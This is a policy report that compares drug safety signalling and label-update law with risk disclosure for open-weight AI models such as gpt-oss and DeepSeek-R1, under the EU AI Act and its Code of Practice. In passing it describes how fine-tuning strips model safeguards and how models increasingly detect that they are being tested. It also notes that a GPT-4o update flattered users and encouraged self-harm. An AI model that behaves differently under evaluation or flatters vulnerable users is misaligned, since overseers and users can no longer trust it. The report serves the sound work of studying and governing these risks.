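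Publicity can produce a false signal. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, looked up reports of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the World Health Organization's database. There was one report up to 1998. In 1999, after researchers had published a fraudulent and since retracted claim of a link, there were 42, when only 0.4 were expected.

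Sometimes a reported harm comes from the illness rather than the drug. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of stroke with insulin where they expected 114. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 reports of stroke with insulin against an expected 166, so the apparent link disappeared.

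The same arithmetic can hide real harms. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of dangerous muscle breakdown and account for 43% of reports of the condition. This raises the number of reports expected for every other drug. Reports for the antidepressant venlafaxine exceeded the expected number only in 2010, but when Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the excess was already visible in 2003.

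### What a developer cannot see

OpenAI can search the logs of its hosted models for misuse, but it has no logs from downloaded copies of gpt-oss. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that without logs a developer cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular case of misuse to its source. Several work at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, and the others work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Meta acknowledges in its safety framework that methods for monitoring released weights are underdeveloped.

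Tse and colleagues suggest some substitutes but concede that they are incomplete. A developer can study abuse of similar hosted models, including its own, and assume that people misuse downloaded copies in the same ways. DeepSeek, for example, has logs from its hosted service. Those logs probably understate deliberate misuse, because people who want to hide what they are doing have a good reason to download the weights instead.

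A developer can also gather evidence before publishing the weights, while it still controls access to the model. In 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely and through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release was still unusual a year earlier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no mention of it in the documentation of ten popular models from 2025.

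### Outside evaluations and flaw reports

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI has tested several Chinese models this way, and a revised disclosure might include findings like the one it made about GLM-5.2's hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute published a comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. Unlike incident reports, evaluations like these can detect a capability before anyone has used it to do harm.

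Evaluations of new models can also produce evidence about older ones, as when CAISI used gpt-oss as a comparison in its evaluation of DeepSeek's models. But evaluators mostly choose new and prominent models, so they may not test a two-year-old model again unless they use it as a baseline, even if thousands of companies still run it.

Evaluators learn more if they fine-tune a model before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because fine-tuning has broken safeguards that looked sound. For example, Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the leading methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They also caution that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

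Tests of closed models can give early warning too. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommends that the US government treat the abilities of the best closed models as a leading indicator, since open models are likely to match them within months or years. Such warnings help governments and defenders prepare for the next open model, but add little to the risk disclosure of one that people have already downloaded.

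A flaw report comes from an individual, often a researcher or a user, who has found a way to make a model misbehave. The most useful reports give the exact model version, prompt, settings and any tools the model could use, so that the developer can reproduce the failure. Flaw reports are useful for finding jailbreaks and odd behaviour in unusual conditions, but they don't show how often a failure occurs in practice. The developer learns of the failure only if the finder gets in touch or publishes.

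### Incidents, deployers and derivatives

Incident databases collect accounts of harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, for example, takes submissions from the public, many of them based on news stories. These databases can reveal harms that no tester thought to look for. But as with the vaccine reports, a dramatic failure that makes the news will appear many times, while a dull one may never appear.

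Incidents are hard to trace to a model, let alone to a version of it. The victim of a scam that used a cloned voice seldom knows what software produced the voice. The makers of a hosted model can add hidden marks to its output, but users of an open-weight model can remove such marks, which Tse and colleagues note makes incidents harder to trace. Investigators can sometimes establish the type of model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, among its sources for the finding that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of such abuse. Developers could not have learned this from their own logs. However, the finding concerns a whole family of altered models, so a single developer might not recognise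 that its own model is among them.

Deployers and inference hosts can see failures that developers can't. A bank that runs an assistant has its conversations, its customers' complaints and a record of which model it installed. An inference host can see failures across many customers and knows how many requests it handled, so it could calculate failures per million requests, though only for its own traffic and as far as its privacy promises allow. Drug regulators lack a comparable count of exposures. But deployers and hosts may not pass this information on. Most drug harms go unreported, even though doctors have an established reporting system and a professional interest in patients' safety. A bank has less reason to tell a developer, possibly one in another country, about an embarrassing failure. The law requires some developers to report serious incidents, but they can report only the ones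 they hear about.

Derivatives on public hubs are the only kind of downstream use that a developer can inspect directly. Users have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards and uploaded them, many with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the name. A developer can download a sample and rerun its original safety tests to measure how much protection is left. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and the same tests can detect this accidental damage.

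Inspection is harder when an uploader doesn't say which model a derivative came from. Researchers can infer a model's parent from its weights, but doing so across a whole hub would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. The methods don't yet handle merged models, which have several parents. Watermarks in a model's text can become undetectable after the model is fine-tuned, merged or quantized. None of these methods work on a derivative that someone keeps private.

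### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Models are easier to test than drugs. A reviewer who suspects that a drug caused a patient's stroke can't see what would have happened to the same patient without it. Someone who suspects a problem with a model can give the same weights the same prompt a thousand times, change one setting and compare the results. This avoids the insulin problem, in which the patients differed from everyone else to begin with. Easier testing probably explains why outsiders could report failures in gpt-oss-20b within eight weeks of its release, compared with 4.2 years in the drug study. The two delays measure different things, though, because the gpt-oss papers described failures in tests, while the FDA acted on evidence of harm to patients.

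Being able to reproduce a model's behavior quickly helps less when the harm depends on how people respond to it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A tester can reproduce the flattery in minutes, but learning how months of it affect a lonely user requires studying people over time, with the same slow methods that drug researchers use.

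Drugs are easier to identify in reports than open-weight models. A doctor's report normally names the drug, and the drug is the same substance for every patient. A derivative can differ from its parent model, and its users may not know which model it came from. Suppose the table above counted reports about AI models, and that 16 of the 20 harmful incidents involved derivatives whose users did not know the parent model. Those 16 would move from cell a to cell c, and the PRR would fall from 9.8 to about 1.7 ((4/984) / (116/49,016)), below the usual cut-off of 2. The screen would miss the harm even though it was just as common. If users failed to name the model equally often in all kinds of reports, the ratio would hardly change. The risk of missing a harm is greatest when the people who remove a model's safeguards also remove its name.

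Pharmacovigilance also relies on people who want to report, and patients who suffer a side effect usually have nothing to hide. Somebody who uses a model to write malware will not report that it worked, so information about deliberate misuse has to come from evaluations and police or security investigations.

### DeepSeek-R1, January to September 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on Hugging Face on January 20, 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no mention in R1's documentation of any of the five kinds of safeguard it looked for, which included removing dangerous training data and testing whether fine-tuning could undo the model's protections. DeepSeek may have done some of this without documenting it. Because the weights were public, outside researchers could study the model's safety themselves.

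On September 17, 2025, 240 days after R1's release, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed article on the model by its developers. Drawing on that article, Tse and colleagues warn that if a model is still vulnerable to jailbreaks, better reasoning makes its help more practical for someone who means harm, and fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. This is more serious than an ordinary jailbreak because it concerns the quality of the dangerous answer as well as the chance of getting one.

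DeepSeek probably knew of the problem well before the article came out in September, given how long peer review takes. By then, it had released a newer version, R1-0528. A company still running the January weights would have learned of the risk from the article only if someone there read the scientific journal.

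## How drug labels are changed after approval

When evidence of a new risk emerges, the manufacturer or the regulator has to change the drug's label, the full document on how to use the drug and what can go wrong. Doctors therefore don't have to rely on a journal article to learn of new risks, as companies running DeepSeek-R1 do. US rules set out how much evidence a new warning needs and who may write it, and since 2007 they have also included deadlines.

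### How much evidence a warning needs

A US manufacturer must add a warning to its drug's label once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) states that "a causal relationship need not have been definitively established", because waiting for proof would often let the drug harm more patients. A broader rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires an update whenever new information makes a label inaccurate, false or misleading.

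"Reasonable evidence" has no numerical definition, and a high proportional reporting ratio isn't enough by itself. Harpaz and colleagues collected 975 label changes from 2013, counting each combination of drug, harm and label section separately. They noted that no document describes how the FDA's panels weigh the evidence when deciding on such changes.

European decisions suggest which safety signals lead to label changes. Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, studied 172 signals on which the EU's drug safety committee had either updated the label or closed the case without action. The committee updated the label in 101 cases, and in 43% of those its only evidence was individual case reports. Signals backed by at least three types of evidence had about eight times the odds of an update,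 though only 20 signals had that much support and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 40. A serious harm and a plausible biological mechanism each raised the odds about fourfold.

Unusually frequent reporting made no measurable difference to whether a signal led to an update. Of the signals with unusually frequent reports, 56% led to one, compared with 60% of the rest. The statistics may help get a signal noticed, but the committee bases its decision on other things.

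### From side effect to boxed warning

US drug labels place more serious kinds of risk higher up, in an order set by federal regulations (published online in the eCFR). Contraindications appear above "warnings and precautions", which appears above adverse reactions, the ordinary side effects. Contraindications are situations in which nobody should use the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit, and the manufacturer must base them on known hazards, not theoretical ones. "Warnings and precautions" covers clinically significant hazards and what to do about them.

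The boxed warning, at the top of the label, covers risks that may lead to death or serious injury. The FDA decides when a label needs one. It normally relies on data from patients, but evidence of serious harm to animals can be enough if there are no such data.

The label opens with a summary called Highlights, where the boxed warning can take up at most 20 lines. Highlights must also list recent major changes, with the month and year of each, and keep them listed for at least a year. A doctor who last read the label in the spring can therefore quickly see which sections have changed since then.

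Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, found boxed warnings on 626 drugs at the end of 2025. The most common warnings, on 165 of the drugs, were about harms to the heart and circulation.

### Adding a warning before approval

The FDA must approve most label changes before the manufacturer can use the new text. The main exception is a route called "changes being effected", which lets the manufacturer distribute the drug with the new label as soon as the FDA receives the text, according to the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA, or new drug application, is what a company files to sell a new medicine).

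A manufacturer can use this route to add or strengthen a warning, tighten dosage instructions for safety, or delete an unsupported claim that the drug works. It can't use the route to soften a warning. This difference makes sense because a missing warning usually does more harm over a few months than an unnecessary one, and a manufacturer has a commercial reason to soften its warnings.

A manufacturer can use the early route to add a new hazard to the body of the label at once, but it needs prior approval to change Highlights, the summary that busy doctors are most likely to read. It also needs prior approval to change the summary of a boxed warning.

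A rule from the FDA (2008) also confined the route to newly acquired information with sufficient evidence of a causal link. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* that this set the same standard for warnings a company may add as for those it must add. It wanted companies to be free to warn doctors earlier, on weaker evidence. The objection has force because a single standard leaves companies no quick way to put an early suspicion on the label. But a lower standard would let companies protect themselves from lawsuits by listing every conceivable harm, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

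Every quarter, the FDA publishes a list of potential signals of drug risks that it is evaluating. It cautions that a drug's appearance on the list doesn't mean the FDA has found a causal link. Doctors can thus learn of a suspected risk without the label presenting it as established.

### When the FDA orders a change

Until 2007, the FDA could press a manufacturer to change a drug's label but could not directly order a change. Congress gave it that power in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which added section 505(o)(4) to the main drug law, according to the FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013). The FDA's draft replacement for that guidance, *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), sets out the procedure for ordering a change.

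The FDA sends the manufacturer a letter that describes the new information and proposes label wording. The information must concern a serious risk, but it can come from a new analysis of old data. The manufacturer then has 30 days to submit new label text or explain why no change is justified.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since the FDA's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer submits its own text or a rebuttal | 30 days | 30 |
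| FDA and manufacturer discuss it | 30 days, unless the FDA extends this | 60 |
| FDA issues an order | 15 days | 75 |
| Manufacturer submits the text as ordered | 15 days | 90 |
| FDA approves the text | Usually 15 days | 105 |
| Manufacturer posts the new label on its website | 10 days | 115 |

A manufacturer that accepts the FDA's wording could finish changing its label in about 85 days, because the FDA aims to approve such text within 45 days of receiving it. A manufacturer that resists can add a month, or more if it appeals. It must appeal within five days of the order. These deadlines apply only after the FDA sends its letter, so they don't limit how long the agency may take to decide that a warning is needed.

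A company that violates an FDA order to change a label can be fined up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding. These fines are small for a large drug company, but the company also can't legally ship the drug while in violation, and the government can seize it. The FDA expects such orders to be rare, presumably because manufacturers know the penalties.

The duty covers drugs that a company has stopped selling, until the FDA withdraws their approval. When a risk affects drugs from several manufacturers, the FDA plans to write to all of them on the same day, agree on common wording and approve the new labels together.

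### Weakening or removing a warning

Boxed warnings are rarely removed from drug labels. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues (2024) counted 65 new boxed warnings, 151 revised ones and nine removals between January 2015 and January 2024. Evidence gathered after approval supported 169 of the 216 new and revised warnings. They also observed that there are no proper rules for removing a boxed warning.

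The FDA has removed warnings when better evidence pointed to a smaller risk. In 2020 it removed a boxed warning about leg and foot amputations from the label of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, after new trial data suggested that the risk was lower than it had thought, given proper monitoring. It can also move a warning to a less prominent part of the label. In 2021 it removed the heart drug propranolol's boxed warning about chest pain in patients who suddenly stop treatment, but kept the warning under warnings and precautions.

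A boxed warning can last more than 20 years. The FDA added one to menopausal hormone therapy in 2003, after a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, linked the treatment to heart disease, stroke and breast cancer. Most women in the trial were over 60, older than women usually are when they start treatment, and later analyses found a better balance of benefit and risk in those who started younger. In November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on products that deliver estrogen alone to the whole body.

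### The European system

European regulators re-examine drugs on a schedule as well as in response to safety signals. Manufacturers submit periodic safety reports, which now evaluate a drug's benefits and risks using all the data gathered so far, according to *European Union pharmacovigilance capabilities*. These reports used to cover only the period since the previous one. A harm that looks like coincidence in each year's data can become clear when the data are combined.

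When someone detects a signal, one national regulator or an appointed expert first confirms that it deserves attention. The signal then goes to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the European Medicines Agency's drug safety committee. As *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* describes, PRAC decides how urgent the signal is, can get further data from the manufacturer, and may recommend no action, more research or a label change. The agency translates PRAC's wording into every official EU language and publishes the committee's agendas and minutes, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Report on pharmacovigilance tasks from EU Member States*.

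PRAC can also recommend a letter to doctors and other health professionals, who would otherwise have to notice the label change themselves. In the committee's first 18 months, the median decision on these letters took zero days and the slowest took 153, according to *A description of signals during the first 18 months*.

National regulators then publish the letters at different speeds. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares warnings about drugs that the EU approved between 2001 and 2010. Britain, then still a member, and France both published 63 of these warnings, on dates that differed by a median of 12 days. Britain published 52 of them first.

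### Who has to update the label

Patients in the US can sue a drug manufacturer under state law for failing to warn them of a danger. Manufacturers have argued that the FDA controls their labels, and that federal law overrides a state-law duty when meeting it would have broken federal law. Three Supreme Court cases depended on whether that defence applied.

Diana Levine sued the drug manufacturer Wyeth after she lost a forearm to gangrene. A clinic had injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and the drug had reached an artery. Wyeth had warned of this danger on the label but had not told clinicians to avoid the method of injection. It argued that it could not depart from the text the FDA had approved. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled for Levine, reasoning that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning through the "changes being effected" route and that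 a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. Wyeth would have had a defence only if there had been clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

Two years later, the Court ruled the other way on generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies may sell once a brand-name drug's legal protection ends. The patients in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach medicine, for years. A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name version, so the manufacturers could not have strengthened the warning on their own. They could have asked the FDA for help, but the Court held that this did not make them liable. The majority accepted that the distinction would make little sense to the patients, who could have sued if a pharmacist had given them the brand-name drug.

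*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) clarified the defence left open in Levine's case. Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 to approve a warning about stress fractures for its osteoporosis drug Fosamax, and the FDA had rejected the wording. Patients with unusual thigh bone fractures argued that Merck could have tried again with better wording. The Court held that a judge, rather than a jury, decides whether the FDA would have refused a warning. To use this defence, the manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA replied that it would not approve one.

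The threat of such lawsuits gives brand-name manufacturers a strong incentive to update labels promptly, as AJMC's *FDA's Generic-Drug Label Rule Draws Controversy* (2014) explains. Generic manufacturers, whose drugs filled about 3.4 billion prescriptions, largely escaped that threat.

### Generic drugs and derivative models

Generic manufacturers are allowed to change a safety warning only to match the brand-name label or follow an FDA instruction, according to Public Citizen. This leaves a gap when the brand-name company stops selling the drug. Allison Zieve, a lawyer at Public Citizen, cited a 2012 industry study in which 45% of generics had no brand-name version still on the market. Public Citizen also identified 53 drugs that had received a new boxed warning after generics went on sale, and 11 of those drugs were available only as generics.

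The FDA (2013) proposed letting generic manufacturers use the early route too. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that their labels could then have differed from the brand's for a time. Drug companies suggested an alternative in which the FDA would review everyone's data, settle the wording and give all manufacturers 30 days to adopt it. The Los Angeles Times' *New warning rule for users of generic drugs is left in limbo* (2016) reported that the FDA had repeatedly put off its decision. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018.

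In a statement republished by Cancer Health, the FDA said that generic companies often lack the data to judge a new risk, and that conflicting labels for the same drug could confuse patients and doctors. Both are fair objections to letting each company write its own warning, but they don't address what happens when a drug's original manufacturer is gone. Zieve argued that this could leave no company watching for new risks.

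The FDA can fill part of that gap. Its power to order changes extends to generics when the brand-name drug is off the market. Under a separate law summarised by PolicyRisk, it can select certain outdated labels and tell generic manufacturers what to change. The manufacturers then have 30 days to agree or object. In both cases, though, the FDA has to start the process.

People who make derivatives of open-weight models are like generic drug manufacturers. They distribute something based on another organisation's work, usually without its unpublished test results. If the developer loses interest in an old model, its derivatives can stay in use with nobody looking for new risks, like generics whose brand-name version is no longer sold. No agency is responsible for updating the derivatives' model cards.

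But the rules on generics would not suit derivative models well. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand, so a warning about one applies to the other. A quantized model may be close enough to its parent for the same approach to work, but a model fine-tuned to remove refusals is more like a new drug.

Makers of derivative models can also publish a warning without waiting for the developer. The FDA's point about missing data is weaker for them, because they have the weights and can test the model directly. But they have no obligation to pass on the developer's warnings. A sensible rule would require them to keep each warning unless testing shows that it no longer applies.

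### How long the changes take

Most of the delay in changing a drug label comes before anyone writes the new text. The FDA published 603 potential safety signals from 2008 to 2019 and had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, HCPLive reported. Of those 413, 78% led to regulatory action. The 190 unresolved signals had been open for about two years or more. In March 2026, the FDA was still evaluating a signal from the last quarter of 2023, a possible link between acetaminophen (paracetamol) and a dangerous build-up of acid in the body.

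A drug's label can change within months of the FDA publicizing a safety concern. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives dates for three drugs. The FDA issued an advisory about liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin in January 2006, and the label changed that June. The gap was two months for varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, and three months for the diabetes drug exenatide.

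In Europe, the median time from a confirmed signal to a PRAC recommendation was five months, and the fastest recommendation took five days, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medicine product information changed 228 times*. The European Medicines Agency received more than 26,000 potential signals over about six years. PRAC investigated 453, and about half of its recommendations led to label changes. The five-month median therefore covers only the small group of signals that had already passed heavy screening.

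The delays are much longer when measured from approval. Zieve cited FDA research in which the median time from approval was 10 years for new boxed warnings and 13 years for new contraindications. The earlier median of 4.2 years to a first safety event came from a study of recently approved drugs, while the FDA's figures include warnings added to very old drugs.

The FDA's power to order label changes hasn't clearly shortened the time to a drug's first safety action. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* covers 560 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. AJMC reported that the first action came sooner for drugs approved after the 2007 law took effect, but that the difference was not statistically significant. The best estimate was a 60% fall in the time, with a plausible range from an 85% fall to a 7% rise. A large improvement is possible, but the deadlines in section 505(o)(4) might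 explain little of it, because they don't apply to the years it takes to discover a harm.

Generic labels add another delay. The FDA says generic manufacturers should update their labels as soon as possible after it approves a change to the brand's label, and that they have 30 days once it notifies them of a required safety change. *Generic Drug Labels Frequently Differ from Branded Equivalents* (Pharmacy Times, 2013) describes a study of 1,040 drugs with more than one manufacturer, which found that for 68% of them, a generic label listed different side effects from the brand's. The study compared labels at one moment, so it doesn't show how long the mismatches lasted.

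Congress allows some of this delay. According to the FDA, if a brand-name drug's label changes in the 90 days before a generic is due for approval, the agency can in some cases approve the generic with the older text. This prevents a late label change from keeping a cheaper drug off the market.

### What open-weight developers could copy

Developers could adopt several of these rules without a regulator. The evidence standard suits AI models well, since a failure that outsiders can reproduce on the released weights is already better evidence of cause than many drug warnings have. Developers would find it harder to decide whether a failure is serious enough to mention, and ranking warnings by severity would help. A minor weakness could go in the body of the model card and a severe one in a box at the top.

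Developers could also publish stronger warnings immediately but ask an outside reviewer to check any change that weakens one. They could start the card with a dated list of recent changes, which OpenAI's card for gpt-oss didn't have. They could promise to answer any credible report within 30 days, either by revising the card or by publishing their reasons for not revising it. That could make developers more open than the FDA, which keeps most of its letters to single companies confidential.

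Other features work only because companies need a licence to sell a prescription drug, so the FDA knows who they all are. It can write to all of them on the same day, require identical wording, and make it illegal to ship a drug if its manufacturer refuses. It can also judge a manufacturer's rebuttal against competitors' data. No agency has a list of everyone who publishes open-weight models, because anyone can publish a derivative.

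Licensing developers would solve only part of this problem. An agency could then order OpenAI to revise a model card and stop it from releasing new models until it did, but a company that downloaded the weights last year might never return to the download page and see the revision. A revised drug label has repeated chances to reach the people who need it, because pharmacies keep buying new stock and patients come back for new prescriptions.

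## Legal duties to update disclosures for AI models

A developer that publishes a model's weights in the European Union may be legally required to keep the model's risk documentation current, but only if the model is very large or its licence isn't fully open. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety reports, but neither state requires a new report when someone finds a risk in a model that hasn't changed.

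### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under Article 53, a provider (roughly, the developer that puts the model on the EU market) must write two sets of documents and keep both up to date. The first describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and regulators can ask to see it. The second is for companies that build the model into their products, and must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

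Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from both duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The Act's preamble treats this openness as a form of transparency. That makes more sense for facts about how the model is built, which anyone can inspect, than for risks, since a bank doesn't learn about a new jailbreak by hosting the weights.

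The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

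Rough estimates suggest that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1 are below the compute threshold, and so exempt unless the Commission designates them. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so even at full speed, training would have taken about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), with 37 billion weights active at a time. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold.

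Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into line with the EU AI Act. The extra time applies to Llama 3.1 and the original R1, but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cut-off.

### The Code of Practice

The Act contains little detail about when documentation has to change. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code to fill this gap. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

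Under Measure 1.1 of the transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form when they put a model on the market, and update the form when the information changes. They keep the old versions for ten years. The form mostly records facts such as the model's size, architecture, licence, training data and energy use. Few of these change once the weights are published, so the measure would rarely produce a new risk warning. The measure also doesn't apply to models exempt under Article 53(2).

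The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is more useful here, although it covers only models with systemic risk. Each signatory's Model Report must centre on a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If OpenAI had written such a list for gpt-oss, it might have included a steep fall in the cost of retraining the model, which OpenAI had already marked as something to estimate later.

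Signatories then have to watch for evidence that the justification no longer holds. The example methods in Measure 3.5 include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, supporting academic studies, and searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Most of these methods work without access to usage logs, so a developer of open-weight models could adopt them. A signatory that also runs the model in its own products must monitor it there.

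Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. Deployers could therefore learn of a serious flaw from the evaluator within about six weeks, even if the developer has written nothing about it.

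### Five grounds for updating a Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification has been "materially undermined". They must do so even without proof, just as "reasonable evidence" is enough to trigger a new drug warning. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds, all of which can arise without any change to the model's weights.

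| Ground for an update | How it could arise with unchanged weights |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance has come true | Retraining becomes cheaper than the report assumed |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools have changed materially | Someone builds a harness that gives the model new tools or more time to work |
| People use the model differently, or build it into different systems | Hospitals adopt a model that the developer expected programmers to use |
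| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Attackers use another developer's comparable model to break into a company |
| Evaluations no longer hold up, testing methods have improved, or the assessment is otherwise materially inaccurate | A new jailbreak defeats a safeguard that the report described as strong |

The fifth ground fits open-weight models best because it depends only on what people know. The second is harder to interpret. Its examples are further training, extra tools and more computing power when the model answers, but it is unclear whether a change made by an outsider counts. It probably should, since signatories are supposed to consider, as far as they can foresee, what other software people may build the model into.

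A signatory may have to revise its report because of an incident involving a competitor's model. This ground for revision is broader than any in the drug rules, where a warning normally concerns the company's own product or class of products.

To make an update, the signatory must carry out a full assessment of the model's systemic risks, although it can reuse the parts that are still sound. It then updates the whole report and adds a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. The changelog would be a clear improvement on the gpt-oss card. But a full assessment is a lot of work when only one more weakness has been found, and a developer that wants to avoid the work has a reason to decide that the justification hasn't been "materially" undermined.

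The Code also sets no fixed number of days for finishing an update, including when an outsider finds a risk in old weights. Signatories should complete it within "a reasonable amount of time" after they learn of the grounds for it. If the update is needed because they deliberately changed the model, they must finish it before releasing the change.

### The six-month rule

Signatories must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an updated report at least every six months for any model among their most capable on the market. This requirement may well do nothing for open-weight models, though it could have worked like the periodic safety reports for European medicines.

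A signatory can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks have already been found acceptable. A developer of open weights can easily claim the first exception by arguing that the same weights have the same capabilities, and that a newly found jailbreak was possible from the start.

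One can reasonably argue, however, that the six-month duty still applies when the tools around a model have improved. The second ground for an update and this exception both use the words "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" (affordances are roughly what the model's tools and surroundings allow it to do), so if a new harness counts as a change for one, it should count for the other. The argument doesn't work for a discovery where nothing has changed except what people know. The developer must still update the report if the discovery undermines the report's justification, but no fixed schedule requires the developer to check for such discoveries.

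Old models fall outside the rule once their developer has released better ones. gpt-oss scored below the closed model o3 in OpenAI's tests, so it might not have counted as one of the company's most capable models even at release.

### What the AI Office sees and what deployers see

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, which means within five business days of its final internal approval. This deadline therefore doesn't limit how long the signatory takes to investigate the risk and agree on the text. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report immediately.

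The AI Office gets the full text, apart from anything that national security law requires the company to remove. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary has to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and it can leave out commercial secrets and anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

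This arrangement suits a closed model, whose developer can fix a problem after discussing it with the regulator, but it suits open weights badly. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risks, but neither works for published weights. Only deployers can still add a filter or stop using the model. One could therefore argue that publishing a summary is always "necessary" to reduce the risks of open weights, which would turn the condition in Measure 10.2 into a duty. The wording allows that reading but doesn't require it, and even then a high-level summary may not tell a deployer which version is affected or what to do.

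Article 53's exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk, so companies that build such a model into their products are entitled to current documentation of its capabilities and limits. A signatory can also choose to publish the full Model Report, since a public link is an accepted way to send it to the AI Office.

### Deadlines for incidents

The Code has much firmer deadlines once somebody has been harmed. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send a first report to the AI Office, and where relevant to national authorities, within a period that depends on the harm:

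| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report is counted from when the signatory learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The signatory must then send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that.

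With open weights, most of the delay is likely to come before the reporting period starts, because the developer has no logs from downloaded copies. Samwald and colleagues partly anticipate this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and people who modify the model how to report an incident. But the resulting reports go to authorities. They can lead to an updated Model Report, which may lead to a public summary, and a deployer hears about the problem only after these steps.

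### Which developers have signed

Several companies that release open weights are on the European Commission's undated list of signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the Model Report rules.

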